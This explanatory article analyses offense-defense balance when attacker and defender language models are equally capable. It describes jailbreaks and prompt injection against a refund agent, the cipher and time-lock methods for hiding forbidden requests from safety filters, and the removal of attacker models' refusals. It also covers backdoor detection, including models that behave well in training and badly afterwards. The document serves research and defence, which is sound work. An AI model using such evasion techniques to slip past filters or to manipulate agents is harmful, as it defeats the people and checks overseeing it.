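# Offense-defense balance when attacker and defender models share the same capabilities

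## Attackers, defenders and what it means for them to be equal

In security studies, the offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. For AI language models, it can be expressed as the amount an attacker must spend to reach a given success rate against a defender who has spent a given sum. The attacker is a model, or a person using one, that tries to get another model to break its policy, which is the set of rules that model must follow or enforce. The defender is the model or system that must keep to the policy while still serving legitimate requests. Developers sell the same models to everyone and give some away, so both sides often start with the same model, and it isn't obvious which side benefits. The question comes up for chatbots that must refuse dangerous requests, software agents that handle other people's money, and AI systems that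 check the work of other AI systems.

### A refund that the policy forbids

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent is a language model with access to the shop's order records and payment system. The shop's written policy allows refunds for unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer wants a $180 refund for headphones that arrived 47 days ago, though she has opened the box, and she asks a model of her own to get it. She and the shop rent the same underlying model from the same developer, and only the instructions differ.

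The customer's model starts by writing a request. It might simply ask, or it might claim that the parcel came three weeks late and not mention that the box has been opened. The shop's model receives this message along with the shop's instructions, which include the policy, and it can look up the order. It then checks the request against the policy. It should find the real delivery date and decline, perhaps offering a repair, but it may instead accept the customer's date and trigger the payment. Finally, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Here a few lines of code can do this by checking whether $180 left the shop's account for an ineligible order. After a refusal, the customer's model reads the reply, changes its story and tries again, for as long as the shop allows.

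*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) builds a test much like this one from simulated airline and retail customer service. An attack succeeds only if it induces the agent to carry out one specific unauthorised action. If the agent gets confused and calls the wrong tool, it has failed the shop, but an attacking customer who wanted a refund still doesn't have one, so the attack has failed too. Because both sides can fail at once, the shop's failures and the customer's successes need to be counted separately.

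### Jailbreaks, injections and how to score them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its policy forbids. The customer's false story is a jailbreak if it works. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term slightly more narrowly, for attacks in which a system's main user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output.

In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The customer could attach a scanned receipt containing text addressed to the shop's model that no human would notice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. He explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from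 the text so far, so nothing inside it separates the shop's orders from the customer's paperwork. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and he recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. In the shop, that could be a payment system that rejects every refund after day 30, whatever the model outputs. Such a rule would stop this customer however capable her model is, but it doesn't help where the shop wants judgment, such as when a customer claims that the headphones arrived broken.

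The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals on which the attacker gets the policy broken. It means little without the number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is

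1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries give the attacker about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, though the attack itself is no better. Real attackers learn between tries, so this is only an illustration, but repeated tries have a similar effect in practice. In Nguyen and colleagues' main benchmark, 50 harmful requests sent to the model Llama 2 without any jailbreak produced no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, unaltered, their strictest-sounding evaluator counted half of the 50 as successes. This evaluator was a second model with written scoring instructions. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, so the true figure could well be lower.

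That last problem concerns the judge, and it can outweigh everything else. The same team tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back into English. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with an evaluator that had scoring instructions. When the researchers read the final replies from one of the three target models, they found that 31 of 50 had translated the request instead of answering it. The refund example avoids this problem because success can be checked against a ledger, which most jailbreak research doesn't have.

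A defender can also make a false refusal, which means wrongly blocking a legitimate request. A shop that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero, but it will lose its customers. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the τ²-bench benchmark guards against this by mixing tasks that the agent must refuse with tasks that it must carry out correctly. Nakash and colleagues filtered legitimate requests out of their test because they were studying security rather than service. That is reasonable for finding vulnerabilities, but an agent could top their ranking by refusing every request.

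### What the attacker can see

A customer using a chat window sees only the model's replies, which NIST calls query access. An attacker with minimal knowledge of the model works in a black-box setting. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Having the weights is a large advantage because the attacker can calculate how small changes to an input shift the odds of the wanted answer, and can automate the search for inputs that work. She can also practise on her own computer, where the company offering the chat service can't log her attempts. NIST adds that inputs found this way on one model sometimes work on others, so attackers can use models with published weights to develop attacks on models whose weights are secret.

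Using the same model as the shop doesn't by itself give the customer this view. If both rent a closed model, neither can read the weights. If the shop runs a model that anyone can download, the customer can get an exact copy, but she still may not know the shop's private instructions or whether a second model reviews large payments.

### Three kinds of equality

Studies of evenly matched attackers and defenders define "evenly matched" in different ways, and this alone can make their results look contradictory.

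An attacker and defender with the same weights are copies of one trained model in different roles. They can still be unequal, because persuading and resisting are different skills and a model can be much better at one than the other. Nakash and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-70B was among their most effective attackers, with a success rate of 73.8% against the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It was also the easiest model to break when it played the customer-service agent, with GPT-4o succeeding against it 80.0% of the time.

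Equal general capability is a weaker condition, meaning that the two models score about the same on general benchmarks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measure it with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and call the difference between attacker and target the capability gap. Even when the gap is zero, one model may have had much more safety training than the other. The researchers also note that models of similar size and generation differ in how easily they break. Vicuna, for example, is notably easier to break than the Llama 2 models.

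Equal budget means that both sides may use the same amount of computing, money or time, whatever models they use. This is hard to arrange. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with the same number of replies can need different amounts of computing, because one may call on helper models, do heavy calculation or draw out longer answers. Changing the budgets can also change which attack does better. Against Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. After the researchers cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five answers instead of one, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. It also matters what the budget covers. If a shop matches an attacking customer's total spending but spreads it over a million honest conversations, it has almost nothing to spend on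 defending against her.

So suppose the refund contest has the strictest equality of models, identical weights on both sides. Plenty can still tilt it.

One such thing is the number of tries the customer gets. The shop might close the case after one refusal, or it might let the customer open a new chat every ten minutes with no memory of the previous one. This depends on how the shop sets up its software, and it can matter more than the choice of model.

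Both the customer and the shop have information that helps them. Refund policies are usually public, so the customer's model can find out exactly which conditions to claim. The shop knows when the courier delivered the parcel, so a lie about the date should fail whenever the shop's model checks it. But a lie about a crackling left earpiece is hard to check from a database.

Who moves last also matters. The shop writes its instructions and goes live, and the customer then adapts her approach to the defence she finds, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The shop can respond if it reads its logs. David C expects attackers to need some practice on a live system, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Experiments usually have to stop this back-and-forth somewhere. An experimenter who freezes the defence and lets the attack adapt allows the attacker to move last, while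 one who runs last year's attacks against this year's defence gives the defender that advantage.

Finally, the customer's model may refuse to lie. Developers train models to refuse harmful work, which can include attacking other models. Panfilov and colleagues dealt with this by first "unlocking" every attacker with a short round of extra training on close to 1,500 harmful examples, which removes refusals and is meant to preserve general capability. This is sensible if the aim is to measure ability, but an unlocked model no longer has the same weights as the original. Researchers who want an attacker that really tries may have to settle for equal capability rather than identical weights.

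### Who is ahead, and who gains

People in this field mix up two questions. The first is whether the attacker or the defender is ahead with the models that exist now. The second is which side gains when both improve together.

An invented example shows how the level and the slope can favour different sides. Suppose each try at the forbidden refund costs the customer ten cents and works 1% of the time. By the formula above, she needs 69 tries for an even chance at the $180, which costs her about $6.90. The level favours her heavily. Now both sides switch to a better model, and the shop's bill stays the same. The chance per try drops to 0.1%, so she needs 693 tries for an even chance. If a try still costs ten cents, she pays about $69. The level still favours her, but the slope favours the shop, and a few more upgrades like this would make the attack unprofitable. If the new model is also much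 cheaper to run, and a try costs half a cent, she pays about $3.50, which is less than before the upgrade even though each try is ten times less likely to work.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how the balance in conflict generally changes as both sides invest more, using formulas that relate each side's investment to its odds of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. If something similar holds for language models, the effect of further investment could reverse as investment grows, and a trend found in small, cheap experiments may not hold at larger scale.

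For future models, the slope is more useful than the level, because any measured level goes out of date when the next model arrives. A shop can't get ahead of its customers by upgrading if they upgrade in the same week. Finding that an improvement helps one side isn't enough to determine the slope. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which more computing for the defender's reasoning lowered attack success, and other work in which more computing for generating attacks raised it. Both can be true, so we need to know the size of each effect for the same increase in computing. An experiment that upgrades only one side can't provide that comparison.

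### Why this has become a practical question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which advisers from more than 30 countries helped to guide, treats the balance as unsettled for cyberattacks. Finding software flaws quickly helps intruders, but it equally helps owners who want to patch them first. The report also points to handicaps for defenders that have little to do with how capable the models are. Operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers don't. Safeguards that block too many security questions can also hinder defenders.

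The refund desk in the example now exists too. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that an AI agent on Amazon's customer-service platform could look up an order and process a refund with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS added three more agent features to the platform on November 30, 2026. There is less evidence so far for the customer's side of the example, but Birnbaum's *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent* (2026), a piece of business advice, tells companies to prepare for personal AI agents that already act as customers.

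## Why equal capability need not give equal odds

If the shop and the customer both double their spending on the refund dispute, the ratio between their budgets stays the same, but the odds may change because a dollar of attack and a dollar of defence buy different things. A contest success function is a formula that describes this by giving the attacker's expected success for every pair of budgets.

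### When both sides spend more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe write the function as

S = F(A, D),

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the success the attacker can expect. S might be the number of forbidden refunds, or the probability of getting one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance in two ways, both of which can change as spending grows. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed exchange rate, so that if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million should offset $2 million. Their first measure is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a result the attacker wants. If the shop has spent $1,000 and the customer needs $50 for an even chance, this measure is 20, and a higher number means an easier attack. Their second measure tracks the attacker's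 success as both budgets grow in a fixed ratio. For equal budgets, that is F(D, D).

Their model of attacks on software shows how this quantity can rise and then fall. A program contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker and the defender each search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

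S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The expected number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side finds one more of them, at random, with each unit of effort. At one unit each, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides rarely find the same one. The figure peaks at 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw.

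In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the rise and fall still occurs if discoveries overlap or if extra effort brings diminishing returns. Overlap helps the defender, who patches every flaw that both sides find. If both sides use copies of one AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is harder to relax, because a company that adds flaws faster than it finds them may never reach the point where further spending favours defence.

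Garfinkel and Dafoe also give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern in other kinds of conflict. First, at low spending, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Second, with enough spending, the defender can fully cover every weak point. Third, fully covering a weak point stops nearly all attacks there. Fourth, the attack achieves something if it succeeds at any weak point and fails otherwise.

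Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. If each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 90% and Q is 50%, ten missiles against ten interceptors give half a hit on average and a hundred against a hundred give five, so more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

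A language model that relies on its own judgment looks more like the ship than the program. A good patch closes a software flaw permanently, but training a model to resist one false story about a late parcel only makes similar stories less likely to work, and nobody can list all the stories in advance. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, similarly argues that human language gives attackers effectively limitless ways to hide what they want. Where ordinary software enforces the rule, as with a payment system that rejects late refunds, full coverage is possible and the model of software flaws fits better.

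### One success is enough

An attacker that succeeds with probability p on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of succeeding at least once in n tries. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 tries. Halving p to 0.5% lowers it only to 39%. If the attacker can make 1,000 tries, p has to fall to about 0.1% to keep the chance at 63%.

When the chance p that a single try succeeds is small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on n × p, where n is the number of tries. Making ten times as many tries therefore cancels out a defence that cuts p to a tenth. To keep the attacker's overall chance at 1% across 1,000 tries, the defender needs a p of about one in 100,000. Measured success rates can differ from this estimate because a model that rejects one story may reject every rewording of it.

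The defender also has to serve legitimate users. Suppose the shop halves p with a stricter filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. If the shop receives a million legitimate requests and ten dishonest customers make 100 tries each, the filter cuts the expected number who succeed from 6.3 to 3.9. The shop saves about $430 in refunds but wrongly refuses 5,000 requests. The same filter could be well worth using if each success helped someone make a weapon. Even then, blocking can do harm, because someone may need the withheld answer to recognise a danger, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

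Adding checks improves the defender's tradeoff between missed attacks and false refusals, provided that the checks make different mistakes. Ten independent checks that each miss half of all attacks will together miss about one in a thousand. If each has a 0.5% false refusal rate, together they wrongly block about 49,000 of a million legitimate requests. Compared with a single check, false refusals grow roughly tenfold while missed attacks fall about 500-fold. Ten copies of one model would probably share many of their blind spots, so the defender would gain much less from them.

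### Who moves first

Suppose the shop can do only one thorough investigation per request. It can either check the delivery date with the courier or ask for evidence of damage. The customer can lie about the date or the damage. This table uses invented numbers to show the chance that one try succeeds.

| | Customer lies about the date | Customer lies about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shop investigates the date | 5% | 45% |
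| Shop investigates the damage | 45% | 5% |

If the shop commits to one investigation and the customer finds out which, she tells the other lie and succeeds 45% of the time. If she must commit to her lie first and the shop can respond, she succeeds 5% of the time. The two sides have the same abilities in both cases, and only the order has changed.

The shop can do better without waiting for her by flipping a coin for each request to choose the investigation, and hiding the result. She then has a 25% chance whichever lie she tells, even if she knows about the coin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player who commits to the best random mix does no worse by announcing the mix in advance. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that this differs from choosing a fixed plan at random and then letting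 the opponent see it. If the shop flips its coin once in January and runs the same investigation all year, a lying customer's chance returns to 45% once customers have worked out which investigation it is.

A similar result exists for image classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats a classifier and its attacker as players in such a game, and finds that no classifier with fixed behaviour can be the most robust against every attack. In the paper, a randomised classifier was also more accurate under attack than one built by adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that succeeded against it. The difference in accuracy was 0.13 under one attack and 0.18 under another. Repeated tries still help the attacker, though. At 25% per try with a fresh coin flip each time, three tries give the customer a 58% chance of succeeding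 at least once.

Committing first can even be an advantage when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. In one of Conitzer's examples, the first player gets a payoff of 1 if both choose at once, 2 if she can commit to an action beforehand, and close to 2.5 if she can commit to a random mix of actions. Airport security works partly on this principle. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes software that randomises police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, on the assumption that attackers will watch before they choose a target. If an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers, a defender who commits to the best mix does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once.

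Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on how patrols can cover targets, the same mix remains a good choice when the attacker can't observe it, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. This guarantee no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and in their experiments it failed in a relatively large number of such games. That is a problem for chatbots, because an attacker can usually open many conversations at the same time.

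The remaining option is to keep changing the defence. In a published proof that NIST announced in June 2026, Vassilev shows that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's argument that no finite set of axioms can settle all of mathematics. It shows that a working prompt exists, but not how to find one or how hard the search would be, so it doesn't determine whether an attacker or an equally capable defender would win. Vassilev advises defenders to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants finding the next attack to take more resources than attackers have. In the refund table, a shop that updates quickly gets closer to 5%, and one that updates slowly stays closer to 45%.

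### What extra computing can buy

Some policies are impossible for any guard to enforce perfectly, however much more computing power it has than the attacker. Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any finite text, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right yes-or-no answer in finite time. The 30-day refund rule is decidable, but a rule against writing any program that would do harm when run is not, so every guard for it will misjudge infinitely many outputs. But these mistakes can be very rare in ordinary use, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop it, which is one reason to check payments instead of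 conversations.

Computing power matters more in the work of cryptographers on filters. Many companies put a small, fast model in front of a large one to screen requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this arrangement can fail if the filter is much weaker than the model it guards. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute

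r^(2^t) mod n,

where r is a given number, n is the product of two secret primes, and mod n means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r and take the remainder t times in sequence, and extra machines don't speed this up. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. The attacker then gives a text generator the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers it normally uses to choose words, and the generator produces a message that looks ordinary. The target model can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter without time for t steps can't tell the message from an innocent one.

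This theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent messages are varied enough to hide among, and that the filter can't see inside the model. It also requires the filter to run for far fewer steps than the model. If the model can run for t steps, the proof covers filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could run for a trillion steps, the proof would cover filters that run for fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, stating that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

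The target model in the proof is also specially built to look for hidden puzzles in its input. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but they argue that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. Researchers have since used the idea in real attacks. According to Quanta Magazine, they used a simple cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because the main models could decode it and the filters couldn't.

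In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written, and up to 88% after the researchers encoded the text. For ShieldGemma, the figure rose from 79% to as much as 92%. The increases fit the theory, but the failures on plain prompts suggest that something else is wrong too. Those failures had little to do with a filter being smaller than its model, since Llama Guard 2 missed a third of the plain prompts even in a pairing where the filter had eight billion parameters and the model it guarded had three billion.

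The theorem no longer applies if the filter has as much running time as the model, but that time must be sequential. A filter that spreads the same amount of computing over a hundred machines, each running for a hundredth of the time, gains little against a puzzle that is hard to parallelize. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Their theorem partly supports this. It shows that a filter with far too little computing can fail, but not that a match is necessary or sufficient.

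In two variants of the theorem, more computing power doesn't help the filter. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model publishes a key that the attacker uses to encrypt requests. Both variants hold against any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computing, which means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Both rely on common cryptographic assumptions and require the shop's own model to cooperate with the dishonest customer, so they matter less for an ordinary refund desk than for a model that its owner can't trust.

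Checking the model's answers instead of the requests gives the defender more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The harmful content is now hidden inside an innocent-looking answer, behind a much longer puzzle. Whether the answer was harmful is determined by a separate measure, representing what eventually happens in the world, that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The theorem therefore still applies at equal computing power, but it depends heavily on that last assumption. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the assumption excludes cases where harm is computable. The shop can easily compute whether $180 left its account for an ineligible order. It would have more trouble with Ball and colleagues' example, a complicated business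 plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients.

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a particular input, the trigger, and act normally almost everywhere else. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a game. The attacker chooses an original function that answers yes or no to every input. The trigger is then picked at random, and the attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. It can inspect the function completely and must work out which case it faces, where guessing would be right half the time.

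If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, defence would be impossible in general, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the altered one. Choosing the trigger at random removes this symmetry. The work began at the Alignment Research Center, whose *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that a random trigger fits badly with the problem that motivated it. That problem is a model that behaves well in training and badly when it notices that training is over, and such a model's trigger wouldn't be random.

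With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and flags the input in question if most of them disagree with the suspect function on it. This works because most samples contain no altered answers, so the new models tend to behave like the original function. The constants in the proof sketch imply that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 × d × ε. If d is 1,000 and the change affects one input in a million, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

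When an attacker hides a trigger in a general circuit, a defender that must run in polynomial time can do only negligibly better than guessing at whether an input is the trigger. General circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The attacker's construction also runs in polynomial time, and the defender fails even with far more computing power than the attacker used. The attacker's advantage is a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to a model's whole training process might give real defenders comparable help.

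For simpler functions, defence can take little computation. One example is a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. If the tree has a modest number of end points and all inputs are equally likely, the defender needs to run the tree only once on an input, and can flag the input if it takes unusually many questions to reach an answer. This takes much less computation than learning the tree from examples.

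### What only the defender can do

Some of the shop's advantages, such as context, don't depend on the quality of its model. Besides the courier's records, the shop can see the customer's refund history and the pattern of similar claims arriving that afternoon. The backdoor game shows how much such private information can help when computing power is equal, although in that game the attacker has it.

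The shop can also keep secret its instructions and the outcome of each random choice in its defence. Every reply gives the customer a hint, so this secrecy weakens with use. If she has the same model weights, she can compare the shop's replies with those of her own copy to work out how the shop's instructions differ from hers.

Rate limits work directly on n. At a 1% chance per try, 1,000 tries make success almost certain, while ten give about a 10% chance. Bans can do even more. Suppose the shop notices one failed attack in ten and closes the account when it does. The customer's chance of ever succeeding from that account is then

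0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1),

or about 9%, however many tries she had planned. With ten accounts her chance is about 62%, so the price of a new account matters a great deal. A shop that demands a verified payment card gets more from the same model than one that accepts any email address. Mistaken bans are another kind of false refusal, and an honest customer may find them harder to undo than a single rejected request.

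Finally, the shop owns the system and can change what a successful attack is worth. It can require human approval for refunds above $100, cap automatic refunds for each account, or remove the model's access to the payment tool while the shop investigates. The customer can't change any of these settings by writing a better message to the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls over the copies. An attacker who only wants forbidden answers can download a copy and run it privately, where nobody can limit her attempts, close her account or make her install an update.

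## Jailbreak success as a function of the capability gap

Someone who downloads a model can also train away its refusals and use it to write jailbreaks for other models. Panfilov and colleagues did this with 22 models and tested them against 29 targets. Their results measure how often an attacker jailbreaks a target of the same general capability, which the theory leaves open.

### More than 600 pairs

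The study covers more than 600 of the 638 possible pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. Each attacker tried to make the target carry out the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. In all four attack methods, a language model writes messages in ordinary language, much as a human red-teamer would when probing a system for weaknesses. The results therefore don't cover attacks that use strings of gibberish calculated from a target's weights, where the attacker's general intelligence would hardly matter.

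The attacker got up to 25 tries at each behaviour, and one success counted as breaking it. A 30% success rate for a pair means that the attacker broke 15 of the 50 behaviours. With so few behaviours, the margin of error for a single pair is about 13 percentage points either way, so the trends across hundreds of pairs are much more reliable than any one result.

Leaving the attackers' refusals in would have given a model that declined to attack a score of zero, the same as one that tried hard and failed. This would have biased the results systematically, because newer and more capable models often have more safety training. The best potential attackers could have looked like the worst.

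But refusals also hinder real attackers, and the study leaves this out. A dishonest customer who rents a closed model has to persuade it to help before she can use it on the shop. If she can't, she has to use an open model, whose refusals anyone can remove cheaply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. An attacker's model that never refuses will therefore often be somewhat weaker than the best target, so a test between equally capable models may overstate her chances against the strongest closed models.

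### The curve

Across the grid, an attacker's average success rises almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, the study's measure of capability. Attack success falls sharply once the target's score exceeds the attacker's.

To combine the two, Panfilov and colleagues convert scores into logits. The logit of a share p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which turns 50% into 0, 73% into about 1 and 88% into about 2. The capability gap is then

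gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The researchers fitted a curve for each target, and the median fit is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the two models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the logit of success is −0.79, or a success rate of about 31%. Each unit of lead multiplies the attacker's odds of success by 5.6, so an attacker one unit ahead succeeds about 72% of the time and one a unit behind about 7%. The attacker needs a lead of about 0.46 for an even chance, which it would have with a score of 70% against a target with 60%. These values come from a median curve, and individual targets can differ greatly from it.

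The table uses the same formula to show what upgrades would do to two models that both start at 60%.

| | Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any upgrade | 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| Both upgrade | 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| Only the attacker upgrades | 80% | 60% | +0.98 | 71% |
| Only the target upgrades | 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

Equal capability therefore favours the defender in the sense that most attacks fail. But this wouldn't reassure a developer much, because an attacker can still get about a third of the forbidden items with 25 tries at each.

 

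The second row of the table matters more in the long run because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If both sides improve by the same amount in logits, the predicted success rate stays at 31%. The rate changes when one side upgrades before the other. If a shop keeps the same model for a year while its customers move on to better ones, it moves from the first row towards the third. The study's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, likewise concludes that existing systems become riskier as open models improve. It also suggests that attackers whose capability is fixed, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models.

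A curve fitted to a single target can show how success rises as attackers get better, but it can't show that the difference between the attacker's and target's scores is what matters. The target's score is constant in that fit, so subtracting it from every attacker's score changes only the intercept (the −0.79). The claim about the difference has to be tested by comparing targets, and it holds only if weak and strong targets have roughly the same slope and intercept.

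If, for illustration, the intercept were −0.2 for a typical weak target and −1.4 for a typical strong one, an equally capable attacker would succeed 45% of the time against the weak target and 20% against the strong one. General progress would then favour the defender. A median would not show this drift. The first version of the study called its result a "jailbreaking scaling law", while the revised version of February 2026 uses "trends" in its title, a more modest term that fits the evidence better.

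### What else moves the curve

The clearest exceptions are the early Llama models, which resist attacks better than their MMLU-Pro scores predict, most likely because Meta gave them unusually heavy safety training. Other model families differ too, so two targets with the same score can have quite different curves. HarmBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so some of the apparent robustness may be overcaution that would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

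MMLU-Pro is a more natural measure of a model's ability to attack than of its ability to defend. Writing a convincing pretext takes knowledge and planning, so a model with more of both does it better. But a target might refuse either because it's clever enough to see through the pretext or because its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones. Better models usually come later, when the developer has also learned more about safety training, so a higher MMLU-Pro score can be a proxy for safety work that the benchmark doesn't measure.

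Near the top of the scale, small differences in benchmark score have a disproportionate effect on the predicted success rate. For two models that score 50% and 52%, the median curve predicts a success rate of 28% or 34%, depending on which one attacks. For two models that score 90% and 92%, it predicts 23% or 41%. The difference between the predictions is three times as large, even though a few badly worded exam questions could account for a two-point difference in scores at that level. Frontier models now score so high on this kind of benchmark that extending the curve to them would require a harder test.

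Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion matters, and urge developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. That seems plausible, but a model that does well in psychology usually does well in chemistry too, so the correlation doesn't show which skill makes attacks succeed. In experiments on people, the UK AI Security Institute found that small open models trained for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones at changing political opinions. If the same is true of persuading models, a small model with the right training could be a much better attacker than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

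A better attacker might also succeed more often partly because it is better at judging which attempts worked. The researchers tested this and found that a better judge made only a small difference, so the advantage more likely comes from the quality of the attacker's messages.

The attack method makes a larger difference. Stronger methods shift the curve, raising the success rate for the same two models. In the formula, a method that multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 would raise the figure for equal models from 31% to 50%, the same effect as giving the attacker a capability lead of 0.46. Allowing more than 25 tries would also raise the figure, and better safety training would lower it. The 31% is therefore specific to the attacks and generation of models tested, and the slope is probably more useful for other settings.

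### Safety training against general capability

If a target's general capability protects it, attackers of fixed ability should do worse against more capable models. Contests with human attackers can test this, since the same pool of people attacks every model. According to the median curve, when a target improves from 60% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, a fixed attacker's odds of success should fall to about a tenth of what they were, a drop large enough that it should be easy to see in contest results.

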